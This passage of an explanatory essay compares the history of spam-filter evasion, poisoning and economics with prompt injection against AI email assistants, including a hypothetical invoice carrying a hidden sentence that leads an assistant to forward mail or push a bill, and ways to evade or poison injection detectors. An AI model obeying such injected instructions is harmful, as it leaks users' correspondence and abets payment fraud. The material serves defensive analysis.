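Here *b* and *g* are the number of times the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* are the number of messages of each kind. The factor of 2 biases the filter towards letting mail through. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets a probability of 0.91. Graham kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single word could determine whether a message was classed as spam.

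To score a whole email, the filter combines the probabilities of its words:

*P* = product of *p* / (product of *p* + product of (1 − *p*))

Suppose an email contains two suspicious words, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95:

*P* = (0.99 × 0.95) / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.9995

Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so the filter would catch this email easily. Now the spammer adds four innocent words, each with a probability of 0.1. The first product shrinks by a factor of 0.1⁴ and the second only by 0.9⁴:

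*P* = 0.000094 / (0.000094 + 0.000328) = 0.22

The email gets through with both suspicious words still in it. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Logistic regression works the same way, so padding could also lower the scores of Hashmi and colleagues' 2026 injection detector.

Graham's own filter was harder to fool with padding than this example suggests, because it scored only the fifteen words with probabilities farthest from 0.5. If everything else in the email is neutral, the four innocent words are among the fifteen and the score falls to about 0.22. But a typical spam message in Graham's collection had more than fifteen words at 0.99. Words at 0.1 are closer to 0.5, so the filter would ignore them however many the spammer added.

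To get past Graham's filter, a spammer would need words with a spam probability close to 0.01, and those words differ between recipients. One spam message got through because it happened to contain the name of a good friend of Graham's and three programming languages that came up in his email. Most people's filters would have treated those words as neutral. Graham therefore wanted each user to have a separate filter, trained with a "delete-as-spam" button.

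A filter trained on the mail of the accounts clerk, Harlow Paper's customer, would soon treat "Harlow" and "stationery" as signs of legitimate mail. It would then be harder for a stranger to pad a message with such words, but easier for an attacker who has the bookkeeper's stolen account and a folder of old invoices to copy.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in his own mail and blocked no legitimate ones. He expected good filters to leave spammers so little room for a sales pitch that many would go out of business.

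### How many innocent words a spammer needed

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game in which both sides incur penalties. Its simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile. The simulation assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. The test mail was 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spam messages the list had received.

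The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer didn't change them, all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could replace words with synonyms.

The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's disguises. For each email, it calculates which spam messages the spammer could have altered to look like this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed only 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. However, the researchers gave the filter the spammer's exact method, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed.

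When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. The spammer relied on words that the filter associated with legitimate mail, but the filter began treating those words as suspicious once it had seen them in enough spam. After the spammer stopped using them, the filter associated them with legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

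A real spammer knows less than this simulated one. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much the missing knowledge matters. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which multiplies word probabilities roughly as Graham's filter did, and the other was a form of logistic regression. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

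| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | None | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search using test messages | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search using test messages | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words backfired. So many spammers were already using them that a random word made an email look more like spam.

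Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat for a spammer who could send test messages. It gave a few words very large weights, and the spammer only had to find them. A company that chooses an injection detector by its score on a fixed benchmark could likewise end up with one that is easier to beat. The filters also wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, partly because some of the volunteers' labels were wrong. The filters were even more vulnerable when Lowd and Meek briefly tested them at 5%.

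Giving the spammer unreliable answers did not seem a promising defense, since the spammer can send more tests and average the results. Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%, depending on the filter and the search. The researchers added 5,000 messages, including disguised spam, to the training data and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attacks.

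The experiment tested the retrained filters on words from the same lists they had just been trained on, so it shows recovery from a known attack. Shire and Kim's injection detector similarly recovered on hard negatives like those added to its training data, but not on others. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, "and hope!", that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

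### Corrupting the training data

Retraining gives attackers another way to attack a filter, because they send some of the mail it learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, the user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

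With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would have turned it off, which is what a spammer would want. The attack was easier to notice than a 1% share of the emails would normally be, because each one contained tens of thousands of words. With twice as many attack emails, the attack contained over six times as much text as all the other mail combined.

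A narrower version of the attack targets a single message that the recipient expects. For example, a contractor could send a company spam that mentions a rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. Guessing 30% of the words in the message changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, although the test covered only 20 targets and used 300 attack emails for each.

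Nelson and colleagues also tried a defense that measures how each new email would affect the filter's accuracy before adding it to the training data. It rejected every email from the broad attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage appears only when the expected message arrives.

Countermeasures can also change how the filter treats certain words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports a proposal to treat a word as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses it. The filter would then rely on words that only the recipient's real correspondents are likely to use.

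Injection detectors may be easier to corrupt in this way than large spam filters. An attacker would need to send millions of emails to supply 1% of the training mail of a provider that handles hundreds of millions of messages. But injected instructions have been rare, so a few hundred emails might be a large share of a detector's examples of attacks. A competitor of Harlow's could send obvious injected instructions inside copies of Harlow's invoice template, and a detector trained on them might start blocking Harlow's real invoices. Nobody has reported such an attack on a mail filter's injection detector, and a vendor could make the attack harder by limiting how many examples it takes from any one source.

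Around 2006, many spammers began putting the sales pitch in an image, which left filters that scored only text with almost nothing to score. Vendors added software to read words in images, and spammers distorted the letters and varied the backgrounds so that no two copies matched. Injected instructions can exploit a similar gap whenever an assistant can read a format that the detector can't.

### From the wording to the sender

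Spammers can easily reword a message, but sending mail requires computers, internet addresses and domains, which mail providers could make harder to reuse. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that shared blocklists of known spam sources pushed spammers to send through botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers. It also reports that content filters pushed them to vary every message automatically and to send more of them. By then, one estimate put spam at more than 120 billion messages a day, so better filtering had not driven spammers out of business, as Graham had hoped it would.

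The researchers watched part of a large botnet called Storm. Of 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the same blocklist at some point. Most of those were on the list before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half of receiving orders.

That blocklist gets its information from spam traps, which are addresses that no real correspondent should be writing to. Any message sent to a trap is evidence of spam, so traps are useful whatever the wording, as long as the sender writes to enough addresses to hit one.

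Authentication made senders' track records more useful. Once a receiving system can check that a domain authorised a message, it can build up a track record for the domain as well as for the internet address. A spammer who puts Harlow's name in the From line can't benefit from Harlow's good record, though someone who has stolen the bookkeeper's password can.

Users' reports provide the labels. Graham wanted each person's reports to train that person's filter, but Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everyone because individual Hotmail volunteers had labelled too few messages. Pooling reports also lets a large provider block the remaining copies of a campaign once the first recipients mark it as spam, even if the wording is new and the sender has no record. But a spammer who gets past a shared filter can reach everyone behind it.

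Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the Storm botnet's address lists to see where the mail went. Of every 100,000 online pharmacy messages sent to the test accounts at each service, about seven reached the inbox at Gmail, two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam at the connection, while Gmail accepted much of it and filed it as junk. A Barracuda filter at the researchers' university, set slightly looser than the default, let through about 131 per 100,000. The researchers warn against ranking the services on one short campaign. They also found many smaller domains that seemed to have no effective filtering.

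### What spam earned

To find out how much money spam makes, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet's command system and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. They then counted the visitors who tried to buy something there.

Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, or one per 12.5 million emails. Those purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the botnet, so they estimated that the whole campaign earned around $7,000 a day.

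At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, sending the 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times what they brought in. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves and paying no one for delivery. A business with such thin margins may not survive a modest rise in costs, so a filter can seriously damage it without catching every message.

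Other researchers looked for what spammers would find hardest to replace by buying goods advertised in spam and tracing the payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis handled the payments for 95% of spam selling products. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes, but arranging for another bank to accept card payments takes much longer.

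The researchers, quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*, proposed that Western banks refuse certain transactions with blacklisted banks. They said a few undercover purchases could keep the blacklist up to date faster than spammers could find new banks, and called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community." Virus Bulletin cautioned that closing three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

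Card networks already had a way to act on such evidence. According to Krebs on Security (2012), Visa and MasterCard forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the merchant's bank must investigate. If it doesn't contest the complaint, it must prevent further sales of that kind or face rising fines. Test purchases linked 40 affiliate programmes, the businesses behind the online shops, to 25 banks, and Krebs on Security reports that 12 of the banks processed most of the purchases. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues justify this approach on the grounds that the advertising makes no economic sense without paying customers.

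### What Gmail's 99.9% measures

Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure measures recall, so it doesn't count the legitimate mail Gmail blocks by mistake. It also appears to weight every message equally, so a million copies of one pharmacy advert would count a million times as much as a fake invoice written for one clerk.

Filters can reach such percentages fairly easily on bulk spam. In the 2008 test, Gmail kept more than 99.99% of the pharmacy campaign's emails out of the test inboxes.

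For spam, the block rate measures something users care about. At a 99.9% block rate, someone sent 50 spam messages a day would see about one every 20 days and could delete it in a second.

"Blocked" may also include messages in the spam folder, where an assistant might still read them.

### Sender records and pooled data

Suppose an attacker uses a botnet to send the Harlow invoice, with its hidden sentence, to 100,000 companies. Everything that worked against Storm should work here, even without a detector that can interpret the hidden sentence. Some copies will hit spam traps, many of the sending computers will already be on blocklists, and a large provider will notice the same invoice arriving at many companies.

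If the attacker sends one invoice from the bookkeeper's account, there are no other messages to pool evidence from. Blocklisting a computer within an hour and a half is fast if it will go on to send thousands of messages, but the attack on the clerk is a single message, which the assistant may read within minutes.

Retraining also works better against mass campaigns. Spam provides a huge supply of fresh examples every day, but a vendor may see few injected instructions, and Google has to generate variants of known attacks to retrain its classifiers. A word list also loses its value as spammers overuse it, while a sentence that only one company receives doesn't lose value in this way.

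Graham's argument that spam can be recognized by its message is weaker here too. Graham predicted that filters would force spammers to send only a bland line and a link, which would attract far fewer buyers than an exciting pitch. Disguise also makes injected instructions less effective, since the rewordings that best evaded Biswas's detectors worked less often on the target model. But an attacker doesn't need an exciting pitch to get an assistant to act. A dull request to forward an invoice may be enough, and real colleagues send such requests every day.

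### Reports when the victim sees nothing

A person who receives spam recognizes it and can report it, but the clerk has no reason to report a bill or summary that looks ordinary. If a filter had put the invoice in the junk folder, the clerk might even move it back to the inbox, which would train the filter to treat it as legitimate.

Assistants could supply some of the missing reports. When Sublime tested the hidden text from the $88,000 invoice campaign, some models recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. An assistant could send that report directly to the mail provider, but it would not report attacks that fooled it. False reports would also be a problem, and an attacker could provoke them to get a competitor's mail blocked, much as in the narrow attack on SpamBayes.

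Providers could also set up a new kind of spam trap, a decoy mailbox with an AI assistant that has no access to real data. They would record everything the assistant does. If it tried to forward an email that the provider hadn't asked it to forward, the provider would have detected an injected instruction without relying on its wording. Like ordinary spam traps, these would catch attackers who write to many addresses, but not one who writes only to a single chosen target.

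### What one leaked message costs

Graham thought that losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam message. Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for a missed spam message, which they called "a relatively insignificant event". These ratios determine how sure a filter should be before it blocks anything. If wrongly blocking a message costs *c* and letting an attack through costs *d*, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is higher than:

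*c* / (*c* + *d*)

With Graham's ratio of ten to one, the result is 91%, very close to the 0.9 threshold he used. With a ratio of 1,000 to one, it is 99.9%.

With injected instructions, unlike spam, missing an attack can do more harm than blocking a legitimate message. An attack that gets through might only move a £480 stationery bill up a list, but if the assistant can search the mailbox and send mail, it might expose years of correspondence. If missing an attack is 100 times as harmful as blocking a legitimate message, the filter should block any message with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack. Roughly 99 out of every 100 messages blocked near that threshold would be legitimate.

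No company could run its quarantine that way. A company could lower *c* by withholding doubtful messages from the assistant but still delivering them to the clerk, or lower *d* by limiting what the assistant can do. Even a 1% threshold works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate. The attacks that evaded Biswas's classifiers had average scores below 0.01, so many of them would still have gotten through.

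Spam and injected instructions also differ in how often they work once they get past a filter. Storm's operators needed 12.5 million emails per sale mainly because hardly anyone who saw the adverts wanted to buy. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of injected instructions and an assistant obeys one in ten of the rest. The attacker would succeed once in every 10,000 emails, which would cost 80 cents to send at 2008 prices. These rates are invented, and many of the successes would be worthless to the attacker, but a filter that made pharmacy spam barely profitable might have little effect on an attack with these odds.

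### Attackers also need campaigns that pay

This comparison is arguably too pessimistic. A criminal who wants to make a living from injected instructions needs a method that works repeatedly, and spam defenses are good at detecting repetition.

Preparation is part of the work of getting past a filter. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test messages was reasonable for a spammer who could then get 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 mailboxes. An attacker who has spent weeks finding a sentence that gets past one filter and works on one assistant will want to use it on many companies, and each use gives the vendor another chance to notice it. Graham recommended using many different filters so that spammers could not tune a message to them all. Email assistants are less varied because so many offices use Microsoft's and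 Google's products, so a sentence that works on one of them may work at thousands of companies.

The attacker also needs a bank account to receive the money, since making Copilot call a bill urgent earns nothing until the clerk transfers the payment. These accounts might be a weak point, as merchant banks were for pharmacy spam, because banks can freeze them and attackers then have to replace them. Complaints to Visa would not help, because invoice fraud doesn't depend on merchant banks. A company can also make payment harder by confirming new bank details by phone, regardless of its assistant's summary of the invoice.

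This argument is strongest for mass fraud, which most of the attacks found in 2026 resembled. It is weaker when one success can pay for the whole attack. A single $88,000 invoice is worth 32 times the sales from Storm's 350 million emails, so an attacker could afford to research one company, steal one supplier's account and never reuse a sentence. A spy who wants the contents of a particular mailbox doesn't need to make a profit.
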